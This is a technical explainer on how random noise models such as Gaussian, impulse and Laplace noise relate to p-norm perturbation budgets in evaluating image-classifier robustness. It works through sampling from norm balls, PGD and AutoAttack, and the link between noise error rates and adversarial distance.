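# Noise Models and p-Norm Perturbations in Robustness Evaluation

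## Noise models, norm distances and the two kinds of robustness test

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "ship". Small changes to the image, even ones a person would hardly notice, can make the classifier return the wrong label. Robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes, and researchers test it in two ways. In a noise test, they add random disturbances to the test images and count the errors. In an adversarial test, they run an algorithm that searches, image by image, for a change of limited size that causes an error.

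The disturbances in noise tests come from signal processing, where engineers use them to describe imperfect sensors and transmission lines. The size limit in adversarial tests comes from geometry and is usually a distance called a p-norm. Many papers pair the two, for instance Gaussian noise with the L2 norm and impulse noise with L0. This pairing alone does not show whether a model that withstands the noise also withstands attacks in the matching norm, and answering that requires exact definitions of both the noise and the norm.

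### Images as vectors

For a classifier, an image is a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 (black) to 255 (full intensity), and researchers commonly divide by 255 so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test bed, holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) gives their format as 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A perturbation δ is another vector of d numbers, and the classifier receives x + δ instead of x.

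### The noise models

A noise model is a probability distribution for δ. The tester draws a new δ for each image, usually drawing each coordinate independently. In the table below, the formulas for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise follow *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), a paper on a network design that resists pixel noise. The formulas for speckle and uniform noise follow *HOLE* (2025), a paper on interpreting networks' internal representations.

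| Noise model | New value of coordinate xᵢ | Physical source |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | xᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ | electronic noise in sensors and amplifiers |
| Shot (Poisson) | kᵢ/c, with kᵢ from a Poisson distribution of mean c·xᵢ | photon counting |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | 0 with probability q/2, 1 with probability q/2, otherwise xᵢ | dead pixels, transmission errors |
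| Speckle | xᵢ + xᵢ·εᵢ, with εᵢ as for Gaussian noise | radar and ultrasound imaging |
| Uniform | xᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ evenly distributed between −a and a | quantisation (rounding to a limited set of levels) |
| Laplace | xᵢ + vᵢ, with vᵢ of density exp(−\|v\|/b)/(2b) | no standard source in cameras |

Gaussian noise changes nearly every coordinate, usually by a small amount. About two thirds of the draws fall within one σ of zero, and larger draws rapidly become less likely but have no upper limit. Impulse noise leaves most coordinates unchanged and sets the rest to either end of the range. Laplace noise lies between the two, with more draws close to zero and more very large ones than Gaussian noise of the same variance. It appears in the robustness literature because of its mathematical link to the L1 norm, not because it models a camera fault.

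Uniform noise changes each coordinate by at most a. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, use it to model quantisation. Rounding an intensity to the nearest of 256 levels, for example, moves it by at most 1/510.

Shot noise and speckle depend on the image. A camera sensor counts photons, and a count with a mean of k has a standard deviation of √k, so bright areas fluctuate more in absolute terms. In Cohen and Gilmore's formula, the variance at coordinate i is xᵢ/c. With c = 60, a white pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.13 before clipping, and a pixel at a quarter of full intensity has half that. A black pixel stays black whatever the value of c. Under speckle, the standard deviation grows in proportion to intensity, so the quarter-intensity pixel would get a quarter of the white pixel's noise.

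Impulse noise comes in two versions for colour images. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, replaces whole pixels with black or white. Cohen and Gilmore corrupt each colour channel separately, which produces coloured specks. The distinction affects how changes are counted, because replacing one pixel can change three coordinates. The fraction of coordinates that actually change can also be smaller than the replaced fraction q, since a coordinate that was already 0 may be set to 0 again.

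All of these models except impulse noise can push a coordinate outside the valid range, and testers then clip it, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping changes the noise distribution, especially when the noise is strong. On a black pixel, half of all Gaussian draws are negative and have no effect, so the noise can only brighten the pixel and no longer has a mean of zero. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* includes Gaussian noise with σ up to 3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At σ = 3, a mid-grey value ends up at exactly 0 or 1 about 87% of the time, so the classifier receives something close to impulse noise even though the tester specified Gaussian noise.

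The choice of noise can decide the result of a test. *HOLE* reports that a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 89.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 63.0% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, and to 10.0%, the rate of random guessing among ten classes, under salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels. The salt-and-pepper noise may simply have been stronger, so these results don't establish that the network is especially vulnerable to impulse noise. The two noise settings have different units, and researchers often match them by eye. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, for instance, used preliminary experiments to choose Gaussian levels that caused perceived damage comparable with that of their other corruptions.

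### Norms, balls and budgets

A p-norm gives every perturbation a size, whatever process produced it:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Take an image with only four coordinates and the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- L0 counts the changed coordinates: 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

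The perturbation (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has the same L2 size, 0.5. Its L∞ size is smaller, at 0.25, while its L1 size is 1 and its L0 size is 4. Which of the two changes is bigger therefore depends on the norm. L∞ is small for changes spread thinly over the whole image, while L0 is small for changes confined to a few places, however large those changes are.

Strictly, the formula gives a norm only when p is at least 1. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) note in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* that they use the term loosely for smaller p, and the rest of the field does the same. L0, for example, is not a true norm, because doubling every entry of δ would double a true norm but doesn't change the number of nonzero entries, which is what L0 counts.

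The norm ball around an image is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of it, where ε is the attacker's budget. Siedel and colleagues report that the customary budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞. Under the L∞ budget, each of the 3,072 coordinates can change by up to 8 of the 255 intensity steps. Under the L2 budget, a single coordinate can change by up to 0.5, half the intensity range, or all of them can change together by about 2.3 steps each.

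Neither ball contains the other. The largest change in the L∞ ball has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A change of 0.5 to a single coordinate, which the L2 budget permits, is about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

These numbers are conventions. Researchers have linked 8/255 to the threshold at which people begin to notice a change, but Siedel and colleagues point out that an exact threshold is hard to justify. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses 8/255 for its attacks. An attack can use only inputs that lie in the norm ball and have every coordinate in the valid range, between 0 and 1.

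### Two questions about one classifier

An adversarial test checks whether *any* change in the ball causes an error. Adversarial robustness is the share of test inputs for which no such change exists. For a single image, the corresponding measure is its adversarial distance, the p-norm distance to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. A noise test measures *how often* a random change causes an error, which is the noise error rate.

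Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the contrast as two formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over corruptions c, which should ideally occur in the test as often as they do in the world:

E over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Here f is the classifier and y the correct label. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum over all small perturbations:

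min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

where b is the budget. Read literally, this second formula applies one δ to all images at once. In practice attackers choose a new δ for each image, which gives them more power.

If a model is adversarially robust, meaning that no change within the ball causes an error, then random changes drawn from the ball cause no errors either. This guarantee does not cover all Gaussian noise, which has no maximum length and may land outside the ball. Passing a random-noise test does not establish adversarial robustness, because a thousand random draws can all be harmless and still miss a change that causes an error.

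Franceschi and colleagues compared the distance to the nearest error with how far a random direction must be scaled before the label changes with some chosen probability. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and with randomly chosen weights, the ratio of the second distance to the first grows like √d, where d is the input dimension. This is because the worst-case change points directly at the boundary, while nearly all of a random change runs parallel to it. With d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so such a classifier can withstand random noise dozens of times longer than the smallest change that causes an error.

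### Searching for the worst case, and training for it

A noise test requires only a random number generator and enough samples, whereas an adversarial test requires a search for perturbations that cause errors. A weak search misses some of these perturbations, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Researchers report robust accuracy as the share of images on which their attack failed to find an error, so the figure is an upper bound on adversarial robustness.

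Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's loss (its measure of error) fastest. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes a series of small steps in that direction and after each one moves the result back to the nearest point of the norm ball. In the L∞ version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

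x_next = Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π the return to the ball. The attack starts from a random point in the ball, so it begins as a noise test and then improves on its draw. Mądry and colleagues also examined the line segments between the high-loss points that different runs had reached, and found the loss along them considerably higher than at a random point.

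They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was reasonable for their own models but proved too optimistic as a general rule for testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident.

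AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning for the model under test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third is the gradient-based FAB attack, and the fourth is Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10%.

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD perturbs the training images at each step as harmfully as it can within the ball, and the model learns from the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a min-max problem, in which the trainer chooses the model parameters that minimise the maximum loss the attacker can cause.

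Noise augmentation takes less computation than adversarial training because the trainer adds random noise to some or all of the training images, with no search. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% noisy images. With salt-and-pepper noise, making 10% of the training images noisy was enough to get most of the improvement on noisy test images. They trained and tested on the same kind of noise, so the result doesn't show how such training affects robustness to other kinds of noise, let alone to attacks.

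### The usual pairing

The usual pairing matches Gaussian noise with L2, Laplace with L1, uniform with L∞ and impulse with L0. The wording in its sources is cautious. Siedel and colleagues say that Gaussian noise "shares similarities" with L2 corruptions and that impulse noise is similar to their own notion of L0 corruptions. They use "corruptions" to mean random changes drawn from a norm ball or sphere, not attacks. For L∞, their procedure adds an independent uniform value between −ε and ε to each coordinate, which is exactly uniform noise. For L0, it sets a fraction of the coordinates to 0 or 1, which is effectively impulse noise.

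In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues note that randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input, uses Gaussian noise against L2 attacks. They add that one can also connect L∞ attacks with the uniform distribution and L1 attacks with the Laplace distribution, but they do not derive either connection there.

Not everyone pairs noise models with norms in the same way. Franceschi and colleagues match salt-and-pepper noise with L1, on the grounds that random vectors from the L1 ball are sparse. The usual list pairs neither shot noise nor speckle with a norm, although shot noise is among the most physically realistic models.

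These similarities do not establish that a model's error rate under a given noise indicates how it will fare against attacks in the matching norm. Even noise that closely resembles random draws from a norm ball can miss the rare points in the ball that an attacker would find. Whether the error rate is a good indicator is an empirical and mathematical question, and researchers have taken three positions that bear on it.

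One view is that errors in noise and adversarial examples are the same failure seen at different distances, so measuring either gives information about the other. Another view is that random noise and worst-case attacks test different properties, so a good result on one cannot replace a test of the other. A third view is that the error rate under random noise inside a norm ball is worth measuring for its own sake, because for many uses the probability of failure matters more than whether a failure exists.

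## What it means for a noise model to match a norm

Researchers who pair Gaussian noise with L2, or Laplace noise with L1, may have any of three relations in mind:

- The noise has a density that depends only on the norm, so that two perturbations of equal size are equally likely whatever their shape.
- The noise has nearly the same norm on every draw, so that a noise level corresponds to a budget.
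- The noise is a uniform draw from the norm ball.

Uniform noise and L∞ satisfy all three relations. For Gaussian noise with L2 and Laplace noise with L1, the density relation holds exactly, and the other two hold approximately when the dimension is high. Impulse noise and L0 match only in a looser sense.

### Densities that depend only on the norm

Suppose that the coordinates of δ are independent and that each has a density proportional to

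exp(−|t/s|ᵖ / p)

where s sets the scale. Multiplying the d densities together gives a joint density proportional to exp(−(‖δ‖ₚ/s)ᵖ / p), which depends on δ only through its p-norm. Statisticians call this the generalised Gaussian family. With p = 2 it is the normal distribution with standard deviation s, and with p = 1 it is the Laplace distribution with scale s. As p grows, the density flattens between −s and s and falls off ever more steeply outside. The limit is uniform noise, and *Limit theorems for the distance between two random points in l_p^n-balls* (2025) accordingly defines the p = ∞ member as uniform on [−1, 1]. Schechtman and Zinn, in *On the volume of the intersection of two L_p^n balls*, introduced these variables as standing to Lp as Gaussian variables stand to L2.

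The four-coordinate perturbations (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) both have an L2 norm of 0.5, so Gaussian noise gives them the same density. Their L1 norms are 0.7 and 1, so Laplace noise with scale 0.071 gives the first a density about 70 times higher. Uniform noise of half-width 0.3 can produce the second but not the first, because the first changes one coordinate by 0.4.

Under the density relation, each noise matches only one norm. *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓ_p^n-ball* (Barthe, Guédon and colleagues, 2005) quotes a theorem about noise δ with independent, symmetric coordinates. The direction δ/‖δ‖ₚ is independent of the size ‖δ‖ₚ only if every coordinate has a density of the form c|t|ᵇ exp(−a|t|ᵖ). The direction and size of Gaussian noise are therefore independent for p = 2 and for no other p.

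The family has no member at p = 0, because exp(−|t|ᵖ) tends to a constant as p approaches 0, and a constant over the whole line is not a probability density. Impulse noise does have a similar property in how it picks coordinates. If it replaces each coordinate with probability q, the chance of picking a particular set of k coordinates is qᵏ(1−q)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, which depends only on k. But a natural uniform draw under an L0 budget would choose k coordinates at random and give each a new value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Impulse noise writes only 0 or 1, which doubles the mean squared change of a replaced coordinate from 1/6 to 1/3 when pixel values are evenly distributed.

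### Sampling from a ball in 3,072 dimensions

Drawing uniformly from the L∞ ball is easy, since each coordinate is an independent uniform number. For other norms the obvious method, drawing from the surrounding cube and discarding whatever falls outside the ball, fails in high dimension because almost every draw falls outside. Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo (1998), in *Uniform Sample Generation in ℓ_p Balls for Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, gave a direct method. They worked on control systems with bounded uncertainty, where engineers estimate by sampling how often a design fails. Siedel and colleagues use the method to corrupt images, in five steps:

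1. For each of the d coordinates, draw a number from the Gamma distribution with shape 1/p and scale 1, whose density is proportional to u^(1/p−1)·e^(−u), and raise it to the power 1/p.
2. Give each result a random sign.
3. Draw w uniformly between 0 and 1 and set r = w^(1/d).
4. Compute the p-norm n of the signed vector.
5. Divide the vector by n, multiply it by ε·r and add it to the image.

For example, let p = 1, d = 4 and ε = 1. The Gamma distribution with shape 1 is the exponential distribution, and four draws from it might be 0.2, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.6. With signs +, −, −, +, the vector has an L1 norm of 3. If w = 0.5, then r = 0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84. Rescaling the vector to norm r gives a perturbation of about (0.06, −0.42, −0.20, 0.17), whose absolute values add up to 0.84.

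Barthe and colleagues show why the first two steps work. If g has density proportional to exp(−|t|ᵖ), then |g|ᵖ follows the Gamma distribution with shape 1/p. Taking the pth root and attaching a random sign reverses that change of variable, so the steps produce generalised Gaussian noise. For p = 2, they produce ordinary Gaussian noise with variance 1/2. The original scale does not matter, because step 5 divides it out.

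Dividing the noise by its norm gives a point on the surface of the ball. The noise density is constant on every surface of equal p-norm, so the direction is independent of the norm, and dividing by the norm does not bias it. Step 3 then sets the point's distance from the center. Scaling a ball's radius by a fraction r scales its volume by rᵈ, so a uniform draw must land inside the smaller ball with probability rᵈ, and w^(1/d) has this distribution.

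In high dimensions, the radius hardly varies. With d = 3,072, the median of r is 0.9998, and 99% of draws have r above 0.9985. Sampling from the ball therefore gives almost the same perturbations as sampling from its surface, with few small ones. A tester who wants a range of sizes has to vary ε, as Siedel and colleagues do with ten values per norm, or change the distribution of w.

For the less common norms, the points produced by step 5 are not exactly uniform on the surface. The division spreads them in proportion to the volume of the cone beneath each patch of surface, not the patch's area. According to *Geometry of ℓ_p^n-balls* (Prochno, Thäle and Turchi, 2018), the two distributions agree exactly for p = 1, 2 and ∞. For any other fixed p above 1, the difference between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

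### Why the draws look like familiar noise

In the sampling recipe, coordinate i of the perturbation is ε·r·gᵢ/‖g‖ₚ, where the gᵢ are independent generalised Gaussian numbers. The sum inside the norm has d independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it comes close to d times its mean. The denominator is then nearly constant, and so is r. What remains is gᵢ multiplied by a fixed number. With the density exp(−|t|ᵖ/p), the mean of |g|ᵖ is 1, and so

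δᵢ ≈ ε · gᵢ / d^(1/p)

Each coordinate of a uniform draw from the d-dimensional L2 ball of radius ε is approximately Gaussian with σ = ε/√d. For the L1 ball, it is approximately Laplace with scale ε/d. For the L∞ ball, it is exactly uniform between −ε and ε.

The L2 case is more than a century old. *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* (2020) traces it to Borel and, independently, to Maxwell. The general statement, in *Sanov-type large deviations and conditional limit theorems for high-dimensional Orlicz balls* (2021), concerns any fixed number of coordinates as the dimension grows, and does not imply that the whole vector is Gaussian. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 falls outside the ball of radius 5.54 about half the time, whereas a uniform draw from that ball never does.

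The L2 limit also depends less than the others on how probability is distributed over the ball. *Intrinsic volumes of ℓ_p-balls and a continuum of Maxwell–Poincaré–Borel laws* (2026) examines a family of curvature measures on the surface. For p = 2 they all coincide with the uniform distribution on the sphere and the coordinates become Gaussian, whereas for general p the limiting density can depend on the choice of measure.

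### Nearly constant norms

The squared L2 length of Gaussian noise is a sum of d independent terms, so the length varies little relative to its mean when d is large. For σ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the mean length is 5.54 and the standard deviation is 0.07, or 1.3% of the mean. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite ball holds every draw, but a ball of radius 5.71 holds 99% of them. A classifier that withstood every perturbation within that ball would therefore err on at most 1% of Gaussian draws.

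However, the converted budgets are far from the usual ones. An L2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.009, and noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 norm eleven times as large. A paper that tests Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 and L2 attacks at 0.5 has therefore matched the type of norm but not the size of the perturbations.

A nearly constant norm does not single out L2 either. The L1 norm of the same Gaussian noise is 245 with a standard deviation of 3.3, or 1.4%, which is almost as steady. Uniform noise has an even steadier L2 length than Gaussian noise, with a variation of only 0.8%. Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle (2017), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for random vectors in ℓ_p^n-balls*, prove the general result. For a uniform draw Z from the Lp ball of radius ε and any finite q other than p,

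‖Z‖_q ≈ ε · d^(1/q − 1/p) · M^(1/q)

where M is the mean of |g|^q for the generalised Gaussian with parameter p. The relative error shrinks like 1/√d. When q = p the draw is steadier still, falling short of the full radius by an average of about 1/d of it. The exception is L∞, which depends on a single extreme coordinate. The largest change in Gaussian noise varies by roughly 8% from one image to the next at this dimension.

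So one can convert any of these noise levels into a budget in almost any norm. The conversion gives the typical size of the noise but does not show whether the noise explores the ball as an attack does.

### Four noises of equal L2 length

Holding the L2 length fixed shows how the pairings differ. The table gives typical values for one draw of each of four noises on a CIFAR-10 image, before clipping. It assumes that pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which matters only for impulse noise.

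| Noise | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Coordinates changed by more than 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 3,072 | 245 | 5.54 | 0.37 | 8 |
| Uniform, half-width 0.173 | 3,072 | 266 | 5.54 | 0.173 | 0 |
| Laplace, scale 0.071 | 3,072 | 218 | 5.57 | 0.61 | 45 |
| Impulse, 3% of coordinates | 92 | 46 | 5.54 | 0.99 | 65 |

The impulse row is calculated from averages. The noise changes 3% of the 3,072 coordinates, or about 92. Each moves from a value evenly distributed between 0 and 1 to either 0 or 1, so the mean absolute change is 1/2 and the mean squared change is 1/3. The L1 norm is therefore 92/2 = 46, and the L2 norm is √(92/3) ≈ 5.54.

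An L2 test would treat these noises as equally strong. In L1, impulse noise is about a fifth the size of the others, while in L∞ it is nearly six times the size of uniform noise. The three dense noises (uniform, Gaussian and Laplace) differ from each other by only about 20% in L1, but a single image is enough to tell them apart. For example, the L1 sizes of Gaussian and Laplace noise differ by 27, while each varies by only 3 or 4 from draw to draw.

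A classifier may be much less sensitive to the difference. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise have different distributions at single pixels, but nearly the same distribution along most other directions. Kabluchko and colleagues cite a theorem by Klartag showing that when a point is drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional convex body, such as an Lp ball with p of at least 1, its projection onto most directions is approximately Gaussian. A linear classifier responds to the noise δ only through one projection, the weighted sum w·δ. If its weights w are spread over many pixels, that sum has nearly the same distribution under all three dense noises of equal L2 length.

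The bounds of Franceschi and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. For a linear classifier, they prove that the radius at which a small fixed share of uniform draws from an Lp ball changes the label equals the Lp adversarial distance times

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂

up to constants, where p′ satisfies 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. They also show that the Lp adversarial distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖_p′, where f(x) is the classifier's score. Multiplying the two cancels ‖w‖_p′ and leaves d^(1/p)·|f(x)|/‖w‖₂. The fraction |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ is the L2 distance to the boundary, and d^(1/p) merely converts a typical change per coordinate into the radius of an Lp ball. For a linear classifier, then, random noise from the L1 or the L∞ ball measures the L2 adversarial distance, up to constants. It gives the distance in its "own" norm only to someone who also knows the weights.

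Franceschi and colleagues extend the bounds to classifiers with a nearly flat boundary around each image. They estimate noise tolerance by replacing the weight-dependent factor with its value for random weights. In tests across a range of p, the estimate came close to the measured tolerance for a linear digit classifier with 84% accuracy and for VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on 200 images from the large photo collection ImageNet. They also give a counterexample to the random-weights assumption, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. This makes the problem one-dimensional, so uniform noise and L∞ attacks need about the same size to cause an error.

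### Random L1 noise is not sparse

The four-noise comparison contradicts the claim by Franceschi and colleagues that random draws from the L1 ball are sparse, at least if "sparse" means that most coordinates stay unchanged. Each coordinate of a uniform draw from the L1 ball of radius 218 follows a Laplace distribution with scale 0.071. The draw changes all 3,072 coordinates, and 37% of them change by more than the average amount.

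A looser reading would require only that a few coordinates account for most of the change. The largest 3% of coordinates account for 13.5% of the total absolute change in Laplace noise, 9.5% in Gaussian noise, 6% in uniform noise and all of it in 3% impulse noise. Only about three coordinates change by more than half the intensity range under Laplace noise, compared with 46 under impulse noise, although Laplace noise has more outliers than Gaussian noise and an observer may well see specks in it. Lowering p further concentrates the change only slowly. In draws from the L0.5 ball, the top 3% of coordinates still account for only about 22% of the change.

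Random draws from the L1 ball almost never come near the sparse perturbations at its corners. A perturbation on the surface of the ball of radius R that uses only k coordinates has an L2 length of at least R/√k, while a typical draw has a length of only about 1.4·R/√d. Schechtman and Zinn show that, once t exceeds a constant, the probability that a draw has an L2 length above t·R/√d is at most exp(−c·t·√d), where c is another constant. Concentrating the change on 92 of 3,072 coordinates requires a t of about 5.8, and changing a single coordinate requires t = √d ≈ 55.

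The worst-case L1 change tends to be sparse. To move a linear classifier's score as far as possible with a given total change, an attacker puts all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight. The proof by Franceschi and colleagues uses a perturbation of this kind, and their pictures of attacks on VGG-19 show the change concentrating on fewer pixels as p approaches 1. For this reason, the gap between random and worst-case changes is especially wide in L1. With random weights, they find that the ratio between the two grows like √(2d·ln d) rather than √d. At d = 3,072, that is about 222 instead of 55.

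Salt-and-pepper noise and L1 attacks both change few coordinates, unlike a random draw from the L1 ball. The difference is that salt-and-pepper noise changes coordinates at random, while L1 attacks target the most damaging ones.

### Noise that depends on the image, and clipping

A density that depends only on ‖δ‖ₚ treats all coordinates and all images alike. Shot noise does not have such a density, because its variance at coordinate i is xᵢ/c, which depends on the pixel's intensity. Its typical L2 length is √(Σxᵢ/c). With c = 60, this is about 2.3 for an image of average intensity 0.1, 5.1 at 0.5 and 6.8 at 0.9, so one noise setting corresponds to three different L2 budgets. Where the photon counts are large, shot noise is close to Gaussian with a different variance in each coordinate, so perturbations of equal density form an ellipsoid stretched along the bright pixels instead of a sphere.

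Franceschi and colleagues tested a simplified version. They added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with variance proportional to intensity, and scaled it so that every image received the same total variance. Their theory predicts that the largest such noise an image can tolerate is between √d/2 and 2√d times its L2 adversarial distance, provided that the decision boundary has no special relation to the bright pixels. On 30,000 ImageNet images, the results for VGG-19 fell roughly within this range, though images with many white pixels sometimes exceeded the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues think this happens because white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not independent of what the classifier uses.

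The perturbation from impulse noise also depends on the image. If every pixel were mid-grey, 3% impulse noise would change each replaced coordinate by exactly 0.5, giving an L2 length of 4.8. In an image of pure black and white, half the replacements would have no effect and the others would change a coordinate by 1, giving an L2 length of 6.8.

Clipping makes even Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise depend on the image. It can only move a coordinate back towards its clean value, so a perturbation inside a norm ball stays inside it. But clipped uniform noise is no longer uniform, and noise levels that matched before clipping no longer match. On evenly distributed pixel values, clipping affects between 7% and 9% of coordinates under the three dense noises. It reduces the L2 length to about 5.29 for uniform, 5.24 for Gaussian and 5.16 for Laplace noise, while impulse noise stays at 5.54. Real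 images often have large black or white areas, where clipping reduces the L2 length more.

### How much the balls overlap

The volume of an Lp ball of radius 1 in d dimensions has an exact formula, which Prochno and colleagues credit to Dirichlet:

V = (2Γ(1 + 1/p))ᵈ / Γ(1 + d/p)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions: Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n. For L∞ the formula reduces to 2ᵈ, and for L1 to 2ᵈ/d!. Siedel and colleagues print volume ratios for dimensions up to 20, but from d = 5 onwards the two columns of their table are interchanged. The formula gives these values for balls of the same radius:

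| Dimension d | L∞ volume ÷ L2 volume | L2 volume ÷ L1 volume |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 402 | 9,037 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3,072 | about 10⁴³⁹⁰ | about 10⁴⁹⁹¹ |

Testers allow a much smaller ε in L∞ than in L2, so comparing the two balls at equal radii is not fair. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, the L∞ ball still has about 10⁶⁹⁷ times the volume of the L2 ball. About a fifth of uniform draws from the L2 ball also satisfy the L∞ limit, but almost no uniform draws from the L∞ ball satisfy the L2 limit, because their typical L2 length is 1.0.

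Siedel and colleagues measured such overlaps by sampling. They compared a fixed L2 ball of radius 4 in 3,072 dimensions with balls of other norms at varying ε. For each pair, they drew 1,000 points from each ball and counted how many also lay in the other. For L0, there was a wide range of ε in which no sampled point from either ball lay in the other. This range was narrower for L∞ and L0.5. For L1, one ball contained nearly all the samples from the other for most values of ε.

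The near-constancy of the norms accounts for these results. Kabluchko and colleagues prove that when one scales an Lq ball (q finite) against an Lp ball of another norm, the share of the Lp ball inside it jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold as the dimension grows. At d = 3,072 the formula for typical norms puts the thresholds for the L2 ball of radius 4 roughly here:

| Other ball | Its draws lie in the L2 ball when ε is below | Draws from the L2 ball lie in it when ε is above |
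|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1.6% of coordinates | 100% of coordinates |
| L0.5 | 250,000 | 460,000 |
| L1 | 157 | 177 |
| L∞ | 0.125 | 0.27 |

Between the two thresholds, neither ball contains typical draws from the other. For L1 this gap is only 13% wide, so an experiment that varies ε over a broad range will test few values inside it. For L0 the gap covers nearly the whole scale, because a draw from the L2 ball changes every coordinate. The L0 entry again assumes evenly distributed pixel values.

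Siedel and colleagues conclude that when one ball contains the other's samples, the two mostly cover the same inputs, and they use this to explain why training on one random p-norm corruption helps against others. Containment is weak evidence of shared coverage. Every draw from an L2 ball of radius 1 lies inside the L2 ball of radius 4, yet a uniform draw from the larger ball lands in the smaller one with probability (1/4)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁸⁵⁰. Draws from the larger ball concentrate near its surface and in practice never sample the interior. Dense noises have similar projections along most directions, which is a more plausible reason for a classifier to respond to them alike.

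## The view that noise errors and adversarial examples are one failure

A classifier's error set is the region of image space made up of the inputs it gets wrong. According to the first of the three views, the noise error rate and the adversarial distance both measure this region, and for real classifiers the noise error rate largely determines the adversarial distance.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give the fullest statement of this view in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that attacks on image classifiers succeed at about the distance expected from the classifiers' error rates under Gaussian noise, so adversarial examples need no separate explanation. The geometry behind the argument goes back to papers that Alhussein Fawzi and co-authors began publishing in 2015.

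### The half-space formula

Suppose a linear classifier with the score f(x) = w·x + b labels an image x correctly when the score is positive. Its error set is a half-space (everything on the far side of a flat boundary), and the L2 adversarial distance of x is D = f(x)/‖w‖₂. We then add Gaussian noise δ to x, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

1. The score changes by w·δ. This is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂.
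2. The classifier errs when w·δ falls below −f(x). Dividing both sides by σ‖w‖₂, this happens when a standard normal variable falls below −D/σ.
3. The noise error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t.

Solving for D gives

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image at this σ is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. The dimension d does not appear in the formula, but it affects the typical length of the noise, σ√d. In three dimensions, noise at this σ would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass very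 near the centre.

The formula also gives the noise error rate that corresponds to a chosen attack budget. The table is for a linear classifier whose adversarial distance is exactly 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Noise error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 16% |

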